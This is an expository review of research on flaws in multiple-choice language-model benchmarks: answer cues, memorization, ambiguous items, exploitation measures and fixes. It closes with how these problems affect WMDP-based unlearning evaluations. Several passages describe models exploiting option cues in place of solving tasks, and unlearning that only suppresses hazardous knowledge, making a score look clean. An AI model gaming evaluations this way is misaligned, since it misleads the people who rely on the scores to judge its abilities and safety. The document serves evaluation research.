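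Memorization could also produce this result. A model trained on an item may be able to reproduce the question and correct answer from the options alone, and BenchMarker would then record the success as a legitimate inference. On TruthfulQA, MMLU and ARC, the three benchmarks with the most items online, only 7% to 18% of the choices-only successes count as shortcuts, compared with 23% to 91% on eight of the other nine.

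HellaSwag is the exception, at 17% with almost no items online, so memorization of published items is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Comparing online and offline items within the same benchmark would be a better test.

Another problem is that TruthfulQA's options often make the question obvious. In the item about turning water into wine, a model can choose the only "no" because it is the odd one out and still easily guess the question. BenchMarker would not count this as a shortcut. The prompt also asks for the answer before the guessed question, so a match doesn't show that the model used the question to find the answer. For both reasons, the real share of shortcuts could be well above 6%.

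In other cases the check overcounts shortcuts because it doesn't correct for lucky guesses. AQuA's algebra items have five options, so a blind guess is right 20% of the time. The models picked the correct answer on 22% of the items, hardly more than chance, yet BenchMarker reports shortcuts on 20%. Most of these were probably lucky guesses, since a list of numbers rarely reveals the question.

The shortcut rate also depends on which model is used. On HellaSwag, it is 31% with GPT-5 alone, 21% with Claude and 12% with Gemini, compared with 14% for the majority vote.

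### How flaws change scores and rankings

Balepur and colleagues then gave the full items to ten models. Average accuracy was 81% on items found online and 76% on the rest. This gap comes largely from pooling the benchmarks, although it is also what we would expect if models remembered some of the online items. Models scored higher on online items in only four of the 12 benchmarks, and two of those four, HellaSwag and SocialIQA, had almost no items online. MMLU has a clear gap, 85% against 75%, but memorization may not be the cause, because well-known facts are both easier to answer and more likely to end up on flashcards.

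Writing flaws had the opposite effect, and more consistently. Accuracy was 75% on items with two or more flaws and 83% on the others. It was lower on the flawed items in all 11 benchmarks that contained both kinds.

A flaw can lower a score by making the right answer unclear. One CommonsenseQA item asks where you could get something made of wool that can't be worn, and lists both "fabric store" and "clothing factory" as options. A model that understands the question may still choose the one marked wrong.

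Ambiguous items lower a strong model's score more than a weak model's, and cues raise it less. Suppose that in a benchmark with four options per item, 10% of the items have a second option as good as the key, and another 10% have a cue that always reveals the key. A model that can answer 90% of the items without guessing or using cues loses 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.50, or 4.5 percentage points, on the ambiguous items and gains 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.75, or 0.75 points, from the cues. A model that can answer 20% this way loses 1 point and gains 6. The nursing exams in Hong Kong showed the same pattern.

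The lower scores don't prove that bad writing caused the errors. A judge may find an item unclear simply because it is difficult. In several benchmarks the comparison also depends on very few clean items, with only about a dozen in TruthfulQA.

Removing the items with two or more flaws moved some models by up to two places in the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from second to fourth. Removing contaminated items or items with shortcuts did not change the ranking. The rank correlation with the full set was 0.927 after removing flawed items, compared with 0.986 for random subsets of the same size. Balepur and colleagues found this difference statistically significant.

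The top models initially scored between 86.5% and 87.8%, so small changes could reorder them. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the judge for seven of the 19 rules, more than any other model. If it tended to flag items that it found confusing, removing those items would have raised its own score. Using judges from outside the ranking would avoid this problem.

### Repairs that create new flaws

Researchers can also use BenchMarker to check whether a corrected benchmark is better than the original. MMLU-Pro, which has extra distractors written by a language model, was harder than MMLU, as intended, with the ten models' average accuracy falling from 79% to 63%. But the share of items with implausible distractors rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with more than one correct answer rose from 10% to 22%.

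One MMLU-Pro item asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The key is "zero", and one of the added distractors is "does not change", which is also correct. If a model that knows the answer picks the option that isn't the key half the time, the extra 12% of items that are ambiguous would lower its score by about 6 points. Ambiguity could therefore account for a substantial part of the 16-point drop, although this estimate depends on the judge having identified the ambiguous items correctly.

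GoldenSwag, the filtered version of HellaSwag, reduced the flaws it targeted. The share of items with several correct answers fell from 18% to 4%, and the share with options of unequal length fell from 52% to 43%. But the share with inconsistent grammar rose from 68% to 79%, because the filters kept more of the items with this flaw, proportionally, than of the items without it. Balepur and colleagues describe this as adding errors, but GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag, so no item got worse.

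Asking a model to rewrite the items didn't solve the problem either. Balepur and colleagues gave GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet and Qwen 235B items from TruthfulQA and a list of the flaws BenchMarker had found. The share of items with two or more flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the rewritten items had a new flaw.

### Removing items that models solve from the options

A simpler approach is to delete items that models can answer without the question. In *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets*, Gupta, Ross and colleagues (2024) delete an item on these grounds only if all seven of their open models pick the keyed answer from the options alone, each with a probability above 0.8. They treat such an item as contaminated, whereas Balepur and colleagues would first check whether the models had inferred the question.

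The filter removed 3.45% of ARC, 4.37% of MMLU and nothing from CommonsenseQA. BenchMarker required only a majority of its three models to pick the key, with no minimum confidence, and they did so on 55% of ARC and 49% of MMLU. A strict filter is unlikely to delete an item because of a few lucky guesses, but it leaves most of the items that a good model can solve from the options. It would also keep an item that six of the seven models had memorized.

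Gupta and colleagues also removed near-duplicates and most of the items that all seven models answered correctly with high confidence when they saw the question. Together, the filters cut ARC by 69% and MMLU by 43% but barely changed the models' ranking. On ARC, the correlation between accuracy and user preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, rose from 0.783 to 0.845. The correlation rose only slightly on MMLU and fell slightly on CommonsenseQA. Most of the deleted items were easy, so these results provide little evidence about the value of the options-only filter.

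Filtering out items that models can solve from the options alone makes a benchmark harder because these items are also easier when models see the question. In Balepur and colleagues' data, ten models shown the question scored 84.5% on these items and 69.0% on the rest. But the models scored 77% both on items that BenchMarker classified as having shortcuts and on the others, so the filter may mostly remove items that are easy for legitimate reasons.

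A filter can also become outdated when a better model appears. Ovcharov filtered legal items with Claude Haiku 4.5 and found that GPT-5.6 solved about half of those that remained. Gupta and colleagues plan to reapply their filters as models improve, but each round makes the benchmark smaller. If models succeed because they recognize true statements of law, repeated filtering will also remove the items whose content the models know best.

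The format of the options mattered more in Ovcharov's tests. LEXam needed no filtering because the options in all 1,655 of its four-option items only refer to statements in the stem. The longest option has 33 characters. In the Ukrainian judges' exam, 59.6% of the options are longer than that and usually state a legal claim.

Yet this format breaks one of BenchMarker's 19 rules, which forbids options that combine others. The format prevents a model from answering without the question, but a model that sees the question can still use partial knowledge to eliminate options, as on the Polish medical exams.

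### Information in the wrong answers

Benchmarks normally score every wrong answer as zero, but *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's choice of wrong answer reveals a lot about its ability. The study analyzed 189 models on 31,554 items from 14 benchmarks, using the probability each model assigned to each option before any reasoning.

Their method extends the nominal response model, which the psychometrician Bock published in 1972. If a model has ability θ, the probability that it chooses option k is

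P(k) = exp(aₖθ + cₖ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼθ + cⱼ),

where cₖ is how attractive the option is to a model of average ability (θ = 0), aₖ is how that attraction changes with ability, and the sum covers all the options. Fei and colleagues added terms for position bias, for how confident a model tends to be, and for guessing on items that are too hard for it.

For example, suppose an item has a key with a = 1, a reasonable distractor with a = 0 and an absurd one with a = −1, and c = 0 for all three. A weak model with θ = −1 chooses the key 9% of the time, the reasonable distractor 24% and the absurd one 67%. A stronger model with θ = 1 chooses them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. The weak model's wrong answers are the absurd option 73% of the time, compared with 27% for the stronger model's, a difference that ordinary scoring ignores.

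On average, knowing which distractor a model chose added 101% to the Fisher information from each item. Fisher information measures how precisely an answer indicates ability, so doubling it gives about the same precision with half as many items. Fei and colleagues could rank new models with only 41 of the 31,554 items by selecting the most informative ones. Kendall's tau with the full ranking was 0.85, so about 7.5% of model pairs were in a different order.

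They also estimated ability from wrong answers alone. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.943 with the one based on all the answers, compared with 0.979 for a ranking based on right-or-wrong scores. Some of the information in the wrong answers may come from which items a model missed, since missing easy ones is a sign of low ability. The models also ranged from one with 70 million parameters to some of the strongest open models of 2026, and such large differences are easier to detect than small ones.

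The extra information makes plausible distractors more valuable, because an option that no model chooses provides none. But it doesn't establish what the items measure. If stronger models are also better at using distractors' style to reject them, the method will count this as ability. The estimates had a correlation of 0.920 with Chatbot Arena's ranking, compared with 0.866 for plain accuracy, so they capture something that also matters when models write their own answers.

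Selecting informative items doesn't remove cues either. Namjoo and colleagues tested their six stylistic features on 95 TruthfulQA pairs that other researchers had selected with a related psychometric method. The features separated true answers from false ones with an AUC of 0.702, almost the same as the 0.715 for the full benchmark.

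## Fifteen benchmarks with and without the options in view

Asking a model the same questions with and without the options tests more directly how much the options add to its normal score. A choices-only score doesn't measure this, because a model that can guess the key from the options may also know the answer.

In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks with and without the answer options. While building STEER-ME, their economics benchmark, they had noticed models plugging numbers into formulas and relying on the listed options. They also point out that people rarely give a model options to choose from. In one collection of real conversations, only 7.2% of requests resembled multiple-choice questions.

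### Four ways to ask the same question

Most of the benchmarks, such as MMLU and ARC, were originally multiple-choice tests. For the free-response version, Raman and colleagues dropped items whose stems refer to the options ("which of the following") or end mid-sentence. This left 7,130 of MMLU-Pro's 12,032 items. Five other benchmarks, such as GSM8K, a set of math word problems, originally had no options. For several of these, the added options came from wrong answers that 60 open models had given.

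The main formats differ in when the model sees the options:

| Format | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Options first | The model sees the stem and options, reasons, then picks one |
| No options | The model sees the stem, reasons, then writes an answer |
| Options last | The model reasons its way to an answer from the stem, then sees the options and picks one |
| Options only | The model never sees the stem |

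The raw difference between "options first" and "no options" includes lucky guesses. To remove them, let A_FT be the share of items that a model answers correctly in free response, and suppose it guesses blindly among k options on the rest. Its expected multiple-choice score is

A_FT + (1 − A_FT)/k = A_FT(k − 1)/k + 1/k.

Raman and colleagues' measure of exploitation, E, is the actual multiple-choice score, A_MC, minus this expected score:

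E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT(k − 1)/k.

Suppose a model scores 80% on four-option items and 60% on the same items without options. Random guessing on the other 40% would add 10 points, for an expected score of 70%, so E is 10 points. The usual correction for guessing gives an equivalent measure. It lowers 80% to 73.3%, which is 13.3 points above the free-response score, and E is three quarters of that difference.

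### Which models gained most

Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher with the options in view. Guessing explains only part of that gap. If a model gets 90% with four options and 55% without, guessing explains about 11 of the 35 points, leaving an E of about 24. Nearly every model had a positive E.

Reasoning models, which developers train to write out long reasoning before answering, generally had a higher E than other models. But the three with the highest E all had fewer than 14 billion parameters, partly because nearly all the reasoning models scored above 90% with the options, which left the stronger ones little room to gain. OpenAI's o3, for example, answered 77.3% of the questions correctly without options, so on four-option items its E could not exceed 0.75 × 22.7, or 17 points, even with a perfect multiple-choice score.

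The raw gap can give the opposite impression. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), a test of chatbots on news questions, answer options raised accuracy by an average of 11.0 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 21.3 for the much weaker GPT-4o mini. A weaker model has more questions to guess on, so its raw gap would be larger even if it used the options only for blind guessing.

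A model can gain from options by working out a wrong answer and then picking the nearest option. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) found models doing this on calculation problems, and some of them stated that their result wasn't among the options. Raman and colleagues looked at items that a model got right with options and wrong without them. Picking the nearest option explained about 23% of these for reasoning models, but 82% and 86% for the two smaller Gemma 3 models. The reasoning models must have gained most of their points in other ways, such as by eliminating options or recognizing the answer.

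Options can also lower a model's score. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) describes models that answer a question correctly in free response but choose a wrong option for the same question. In Raman and colleagues' "options last" format, Qwen2.5-32B had the right answer and then picked a wrong option 67.5% of the time, compared with 0.8% for Llama 3 8B. E is therefore a net figure, and a model that gains 20 points from options and loses 5 has the same raw gap as one that gains 15 and loses none.

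The 2026 conference version of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* adds that the wrong option a model chooses is often misleading about its actual mistake. This complicates Fei and colleagues' use of wrong answers. The wrong option a model chooses may be informative about its ability without showing where its reasoning failed.

### What the question adds to the options

On the "options only" test, even the weakest reasoning model beat the best non-reasoning model. Qwen3 32B did best, at 13 points above chance. Some non-reasoning models scored below chance, mostly on benchmarks that originally had no options. The distractors added to those benchmarks were other models' mistakes, which may be why the models chose them so often.

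It isn't clear that reasoning during the test caused the difference. Balepur and colleagues had found that letting a model reason often did little for its choices-only score. Ovcharov got a similar result on the Ukrainian judges' exam. When one model had to reason step by step, its choices-only score rose from 34.3% to 38.8%, an increase that could be due to chance, while its score with the question rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. Another model, Nova Pro, scored at the level of random guessing on the choices alone, with or without reasoning.

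The training of reasoning models may matter more. Developers often reward these models for correct final answers. In *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, Guo, Ge and colleagues warn that doing this with multiple-choice questions can encourage guessing and simple elimination. Raman and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

They did try to separate cues in the options alone from methods that use the options and question together. Their measure is

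E_QMC = (A_MC − A_O) − (A_S − 1/k),

where A_O is the "options only" score. A_S is the share of items the model got right in either "no options" or "options last", so that a slip in matching an answer to an option doesn't count against it. With scores of 85% for A_MC, 35% for A_O and 70% for A_S on four-option items, E_QMC is 50 − 45, or 5 points. It was positive for all but one of the models in this comparison. The comparison covered ordinary models and Qwen3 models with their reasoning switched off for the final choice, because a model that can reason after seeing the options can exploit them then.

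The subtraction probably lowers the "options first" score too much. Balepur and Rudinger had already objected to this kind of arithmetic, since a model that can answer an item without the question may still use the question when it has it. In the example, A_O is 10 points above chance, and the formula removes all 10 even if the model could have solved those items properly. A positive E_QMC is therefore fairly good evidence that models also use the options together with the question.

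### Harder distractors

Raman and colleagues compared choices-only scores on MMLU and MMLU-Pro after correcting both for guessing. Most models scored lower on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, than on MMLU, which has four, though the two Mistral models scored higher. Most ordinary models still beat chance on MMLU-Pro, with corrected scores of roughly 5% to 10%, and reasoning models did better.

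These models answered from a prompt, without training on the benchmark. Chandak and colleagues did train their classifier, and it could exploit MMLU-Pro more easily than MMLU. MMLU-Pro's added distractors seem to make the correct answer less obvious to a model that hasn't trained on the benchmark, but give a classifier more regularities to learn.

### "None of the above"

Another fix is to replace one option with "none of the above". If each of the k options is equally likely to be replaced, "none of the above" is correct on 1/k of the items, so always choosing it scores no better than chance. When the correct option has been replaced, a model that has worked out the answer should choose "none of the above", while a model that only compares the remaining options will pick a distractor.

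Raman and colleagues tried this with and without the question, using the wording "No other option is correct" because they shuffled the options. Without the question, the reasoning models' lead over other models shrank from 12.6 points to 5.3, partly because a testwise habit backfired. The reasoning models chose "No other option is correct" 56% of the time, although it was right only 25% of the time, and their traces suggest they often took the item for a trick question.

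When given the question, models that reasoned first and then saw a list containing "none of the above" scored 2 to 15 points lower than in the usual options-first format. The 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 chose "none of the above" on only 58% of the items where the correct answer had been removed, and often chose a distractor instead. Some of these failures must be on questions it couldn't have answered in any format. It wrongly chose "none of the above" on just 6% of the items where another option was correct, so it wasn't biased toward the phrase.

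Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *WiCkeD*, made the same replacement in seven benchmarks and tested 18 open models. Scores fell by 12.1 points on average. The smallest drop was about 7 points, for a version of Qwen 7B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The largest was 19.7 points, for the ordinary Qwen2.5 7B, which went from 2 points behind Llama 3.1 70B to 12 points behind.

The method fails when an item asks for the best answer, because once the correct answer is removed, the second-best option becomes the best one and "none of the above" is wrong. Elhady and colleagues trained a classifier to find such items and left them unchanged. These items made up about 20% of MMLU but less than 5% of most of the other benchmarks.

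Qwen2.5 7B's drop is too large to come only from items whose correct answer was removed. The benchmarks mostly have four or more options, so at most about a quarter of the items lost their correct answer. The model originally scored 74.7%, so getting all of those items wrong would lower its score by at most 0.25 × 74.7, or about 19 points. The true limit is lower because MMLU-Pro has up to ten options and some items didn't change. The model must also have done worse on items that kept their correct answer, so the drop partly measures how well it handles an unfamiliar kind of option.

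Reasoning step by step only slightly reduced the average drop on MMLU and similar benchmarks, from 5.6 points when models answered directly to 5.2 when they reasoned first. GPT-4o lost 3.9 points and GPT-4o mini 8.2. The two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning lost only 2.0 and 2.5.

The drop is far larger when "none of the above" replaces the correct answer in every item. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025), accuracy fell from about 63.2% to 28.5%, and additional training raised it only to 57.7%. Studies cited by Elhady and colleagues found that "none of the above" can also lower human test takers' confidence, and that they tend to avoid it even when it is correct. Rejecting every option is a different task from choosing one, so the drop doesn't directly measure how many items a model had been answering through cues.

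### Pairs of questions with the same options

Balepur and Rudinger's contrast set removes cues in the options without changing the task. It consists of pairs of items that share two options but have different questions. In one pair, the options are "the sun" and "the rain", and each is the correct answer to one of the questions. A model that ignores the questions will choose the same option both times and get one right. Niven and Kao's negated arguments and the paired photos for visual question answering work the same way.

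Balepur and Rudinger built the pairs from 7,611 existing items in six science and commonsense benchmarks. They linked two items if the key of each meant the same as a distractor of the other. For example, an item with the key "rain" and the distractor "sun" could link to one with the key "sun" and the distractor "rainfall". This ensured that each key was a plausible wrong answer to the other question. An algorithm then chose the largest possible set of links in which no item appeared twice, which gave 410 pairs, or 820 questions.

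They tested 12 models from 2023 and 2024, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma. A model that owed its rank to cues in the options should rank lower on the contrast set, but none fell markedly. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.88 with five solved examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten, so only three or four of the 66 pairs of models switched order. The ranking was also similar when the same 820 questions had their original options, so having only two options doesn't explain its stability.

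This is good evidence that no model ranked highly just because it was unusually good at exploiting the options. Cues could still have raised the scores, because adding ten points to every model's score would not change the order. Balepur and Rudinger also found that models with higher normal scores tended to do better when shown only the options, so cues could have widened the gaps between models without changing their order.

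Most of the set also comes from benchmarks whose options reveal little about the answer. It includes 662 questions, out of 820, from CommonsenseQA and QASC, where choices-only success was rarest in the BenchMarker audit, and only four from PIQA, where it was most common.

### Splitting a model's preference in two

Cho, So and Lee (2025), in *Choices Speak Louder than Questions*, measured the options' influence on individual answers. They calculated the score a model gives each option, usually the logarithm of its probability, with the question and with the question blank. The score without the question is the part due to the options, and the rest is due to the question. They call an answer choice-sensitive if the options account for more of its lead over the second-highest-scoring option than the question does.

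Suppose the log-probabilities of the top two options are −1.0 and −2.0 with the question, and −1.5 and −2.2 without it. The top option leads by 1.0 with the question and by 0.7 without it. The question adds only 0.3 to the lead, so the answer is choice-sensitive.

When models saw a list of options, about 20% to 40% of their answers were choice-sensitive. The share was 50% to 60% when the models did not see the list and the researchers compared the probability of each option as a reply. Larger models and those trained to follow instructions were usually less affected.

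A choice-sensitive answer can be correct without being a lucky guess. Llama 3.1 8B got 67.8% of MMLU right when choosing a letter, and about a fifth of those correct answers were choice-sensitive. Many of the choice-sensitive ones may still have reflected knowledge of the subject.

Cho and colleagues also planted absurd options. When "Hello, everyone." replaced a distractor in HellaSwag, Llama 3.1 8B's probabilities favored the greeting on 93% of the items, and accuracy fell by 54 points. The scoring method explains much of this, because a short, common greeting is more probable as text than a long description of what happens next. To correct for such preferences, they propose scoring each option by

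NPSQ = [log P(x | Q, C) − log P(x | C)] / [−log P(x | C)],

where x is the option, Q the question and C the list of options, if the model sees one. If the question raises an option's probability from 25% to 50%, its NPSQ is 0.5, and if the question makes no difference, it is 0. With this score, the greeting won less than 0.2% of the time.

### Is it memory?

Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Question Really Matter?*, attribute choices-only success mainly to contamination. They tested 17 open models on six benchmarks, and on MMLU nearly all the models kept more than half of their normal score without the question. Shuffling the options hardly changed the results, which rules out position bias as the main cause. But when they replaced an item's distractors with wrong options from other items, Qwen2-72B's choices-only score on MMLU fell from 48.8% to 35.3%. They concluded that models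 had memorized particular combinations of options.

Question inference predicts the same drop, because a model can hardly guess the missing question from options unrelated to one another.

Cao and colleagues also contaminated models on purpose. After they trained Llama 3 8B on test items from 15 subjects of a Chinese benchmark, its choices-only score rose from 33.3% to 62.9% on those subjects, but only from 32.0% to 34.4% on 15 others. Memorization can therefore produce high choices-only scores, but the experiment doesn't show how much the released models had already memorized.

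They then turned the test into a detector, which shuffles an item's options four times and flags the item as contaminated if the model finds the key at least twice without the question. Blind guessing achieves this with probability

1 − 0.75⁴ − 4 × 0.25 × 0.75³ ≈ 0.26.

The published precision and recall imply that the detector also flagged 26% of the clean items in its test. When Cao and colleagues used it to prune benchmarks for all 17 models, HellaSwag scores fell by an average of 22.8 points. But with that many models, the detector would flag most items for at least one of them by chance alone, and the procedure also removes items that models answer easily for legitimate reasons, so the drop does not show how many points came from memory.

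### Why the results differ

The large values of E and the stable rankings on the contrast set can both be right, because a model can use the options without ignoring the question. Take two questions that share the options 3 and 4:

- Which number satisfies x³ + x = 30?
- Which number satisfies x³ + x = 68?

A model that can't solve cubic equations can still substitute both options into each equation, and will choose 3 for the first and 4 for the second. It gets full marks on this pair, as it would on a contrast set, because it used the questions. In free response it might get neither right, and the difference would count as exploitation under E.

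E also includes legitimate uses of knowledge. Someone who can't recall a capital city may recognize it in a list, or know enough to rule out the other options. People also did worse on FreeMedQA without the options, so a positive E isn't unique to language models.

Some questions are also unclear without their options. "Which is a fact about penguins?" has countless correct answers, and only the options show which one the examiner wants. Raman and colleagues' list of telltale phrases wouldn't flag this question, although one of their sources had already filtered its items for free response. Their grading could also raise E. A program checked whether each answer matched the key, so it could mark a correct answer wrong if it was in an unexpected form. Answer matching would accept that answer if it meant the same as the key.

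The studies also differ in their models and subjects. Balepur and Rudinger tested older models without reasoning training, mostly on everyday knowledge, where there is little to calculate. Raman and colleagues included reasoning models and mathematics, where checking an option is often much easier than finding the answer. Nobody has yet run the contrast set's design on reasoning models and mathematics, and the cubic equations suggest that it would miss much of what these models gain from the options.

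Raman and colleagues recommend that benchmark makers write stems that make sense without the options and show the options only after a model has reached an answer. Delaying the options keeps grading automatic and prevents the model from working backwards from them while it reasons. This works less well for reasoning models, which can start reasoning again once they see the options.

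## WMDP: shortcuts in a test of hazardous knowledge

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack. Researchers use it to estimate how much of this knowledge a model has and to check whether they have removed it. Cues in the answer options are a particular problem for the second use, because they can let a model score well above chance after it has lost the knowledge.

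### How researchers use WMDP

For *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), Li, Pan and colleagues had specialists write four-option questions, at a cost of more than $200,000. Publishing the most dangerous knowledge would be risky, so the questions cover knowledge that is closely related to it or leads up to it. The first version had 4,157 questions. According to *ICCU* (2026), the current version has 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

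Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. A model with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

Removing knowledge from a trained model is called unlearning. It counts as successful if the WMDP score falls toward 25% while scores on general tests stay about the same. Li and colleagues' own method, CUT, changes how a model internally represents hazardous text. It lowered the score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 65.5% to 29.3% on biology and from 42.9% to 24.9% on cybersecurity. The model's MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

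This is still the usual way to read the test. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) takes a higher score as a sign that unlearning has failed, and *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) takes a lower one as a sign of stronger forgetting. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) counts every correct answer on the biology items as unsafe behavior, even a lucky guess.

Li and colleagues checked their test against 122 biology questions they had considered too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This suggests that the public questions are a reasonable stand-in for the private ones. But the private questions were written through the same process, so they may contain the same cues, which would also make the scores agree.

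### What a model with no knowledge would score

Suppose that cues give away the answer to 30% of the items, and that a model knows nothing about the subject and guesses on the rest. Its expected score is

0.30 + 0.70/4 = 47.5%.

Under the standard correction for guessing, this model would appear to know 30% of the answers. A weak model that never had the knowledge would therefore look more dangerous than it is, and if researchers had just removed the knowledge, the removal would look incomplete.

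For example, suppose the model knew 40% of the answers before unlearning, both on items with cues and on items without. It would have scored 0.30 + 0.70 × (0.40 + 0.60/4) = 68.5%, which is 43.5 points above chance. Removing all of its knowledge would lower the score to 47.5%, still 22.5 points above chance, so the model would seem to have kept about half of what it knew.

A model that still knows 20% of the answers but can't use cues scores 0.20 + 0.80/4 = 40%, less than the model that knows nothing but can use them. An unlearning method can therefore get a lower, and seemingly better, score by damaging a model's ability to compare options than by removing all of the knowledge.

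This may have happened with CUT. Always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biology items, yet Zephyr-7B scored only 29.3% after unlearning. Either the model had never used this cue, or CUT stopped it from doing so. CUT also greatly lowered scores on MMLU's virology and computer security questions, so it affected more than the hazardous knowledge. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) found that the standard accuracy score can't distinguish erased knowledge from knowledge that is only suppressed, so a low score doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone.

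### Two cleaned versions of the biology items

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report the 46% figure in *Deep Ignorance*. They wanted to know whether a model stays ignorant of hazardous biology if developers remove the relevant text before training, and they needed a test that cues wouldn't distort.

They first prompted three open models with only the answer options. Llama 3.3 70B chose the correct answer on 54.67% of the items, Llama 4 Scout on 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B on 50.12%. Llama 3.3 is unlikely to have memorized the published test, because its training data reportedly ends in December 2023, three months before WMDP came out.

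All three models answered 405 of the 1,273 items (31.8%) correctly. If they had guessed at random, all three would have been right on only about 20. O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 items and called the remaining 868 the robust set.

The published figures imply that the three models would score about 33%, 29% and 27% on the robust set without seeing the questions. That is close to chance, but as with GoldenSwag, the same models were used to choose which items to remove, so other models might still find cues in the remaining items.

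The second version, which O'Brien and colleagues call the cloze version, doesn't show the model the options. Scoring compares the length-adjusted probabilities the model gives them, as in the first of the two methods used on HellaSwag. This version keeps 1,076 items and leaves out 197 that make no sense without a visible list, such as those with "all of the above". It still includes many of the 405 items, but the model can't see their options together and compare them.

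### Scores with and without the hazardous text

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. One model saw all the training text. For another, a strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspect words. A weaker filter worked the same way for most of the training, but in the final stage it used a classifier to let some of the flagged documents back in.

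| Training text | All 1,273 items | The 405 removed items | Robust set (868) | Cloze version (1,076) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% | 24.4% |
| Weaker filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% | 26.8% |

Dropping the 405 items lowers every score but hardly changes the share of hazardous knowledge that the strong filter seems to remove. On the full test, the unfiltered model scores 27.8 points above chance and the strongly filtered model 14.9, or 54% as much. On the robust set, they score 18.2 and 9.7 points above chance, or 53%. The strongly filtered model falls to chance only when the options are hidden.

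Style alone also can't explain the scores on the 405 items. The strong filter lowered the score on these items by 24 points, compared with 8.5 on the robust set, and removing biology texts shouldn't make a model worse at finding the longest option. The unfiltered model probably used its knowledge of biology on many of these items, for example to recognize which option was true. Deleting them therefore removes some evidence of hazardous knowledge along with the cues.

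The cloze version may err in the opposite direction, because the model must assign a higher probability to the key's exact wording than to the distractors, which is difficult even for a model that knows the fact. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scored 72.4% on the full test and 46.3% on the cloze version. A filtered model could therefore score at chance and still have some knowledge that it would show if given the options. The safest conclusion is that filtering removed at least about half of the measurable knowledge, and possibly all of it.

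Comparisons between models also depend on the version of the test. Gemma 3 4B beat the unfiltered model by 8 points on the full test (61.0% to 52.8%), but the two scored about the same on the cloze version (36.2% and 36.3%). Gemma may have led on the full test because it made better use of the answer options. The 405 items don't explain its lead, since it also led by 9 points on the robust set.

The filter may have removed practice with multiple-choice questions, but that doesn't explain why the model with the weaker filter scored lower than the unfiltered model on the robust set. When O'Brien and colleagues gave both models extra training on nearly 99,000 such questions, each gained about 2 points, which left the gap about the same.

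O'Brien and colleagues also compared filtering with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's processing of hazardous text. Circuit breaking gave slightly lower scores on the robust set, while filtering gave slightly lower scores on the cloze version. We would expect this pattern if scrambling also interferes with comparing the options, but they didn't test that explanation.

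In another experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 1,000 new biology questions, with instructions to try not to make the correct answer the longest option. If it always succeeded, the longest option would always be wrong, which is also a cue.

### Cybersecurity items

The evidence of a length cue in the cybersecurity items is weaker. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, removed facts from a model and then trained it on other facts from the same field to see whether the removed facts would return. Accuracy rose on 21 of the 28 questions they analyzed. The correct answer was the longest option in 52% of those 21 questions and 14% of the other seven.

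They suspect that the model guessed some of the answers rather than recovering the facts. But 14% of seven is a single question, and a gap this large in the same direction would arise by chance about 9% of the time. They also checked the length of the options only after another model had seen the results and suggested that the correct answers tended to be the most detailed.

Some high scores after unlearning come from remaining knowledge rather than cues. Sondej and Yang also tried a method that made the model much less likely to produce the hazardous answer, but the model could still pick that answer from a list. A free-response test would miss this remaining knowledge, which a multiple-choice test can detect.

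Two other problems can keep scores above 25% even without cues. One is that some items test harmless knowledge, which unlearning is supposed to preserve. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that human raters judged 20 of 128 sampled cybersecurity items not dangerous. A model that keeps its original accuracy of 58% on those 20 and guesses on the rest will score (0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20)/128, or about 30%. If it knows all 20 answers, it will score 37%, the same as the paper's own method.

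The other problem is that the texts researchers use for unlearning don't cover everything in the test. *SHRED* (2026) checked whether any long keyword from each correct answer appeared in these texts. At least one did for 92.9% of the biology items but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity items, and many of the matches were coincidental. A model can therefore unlearn everything in the texts and still answer some of the questions.

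### Multiple-choice tests in safety reports

Developers also use WMDP in the safety reports they publish with new models. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, reviewed the biological risk evaluations of eight companies. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. WMDP was one of the three most common of these sets, although the best models were already close to the maximum score. Ho and Berg thought many of its questions resembled a science quiz more than real laboratory work.

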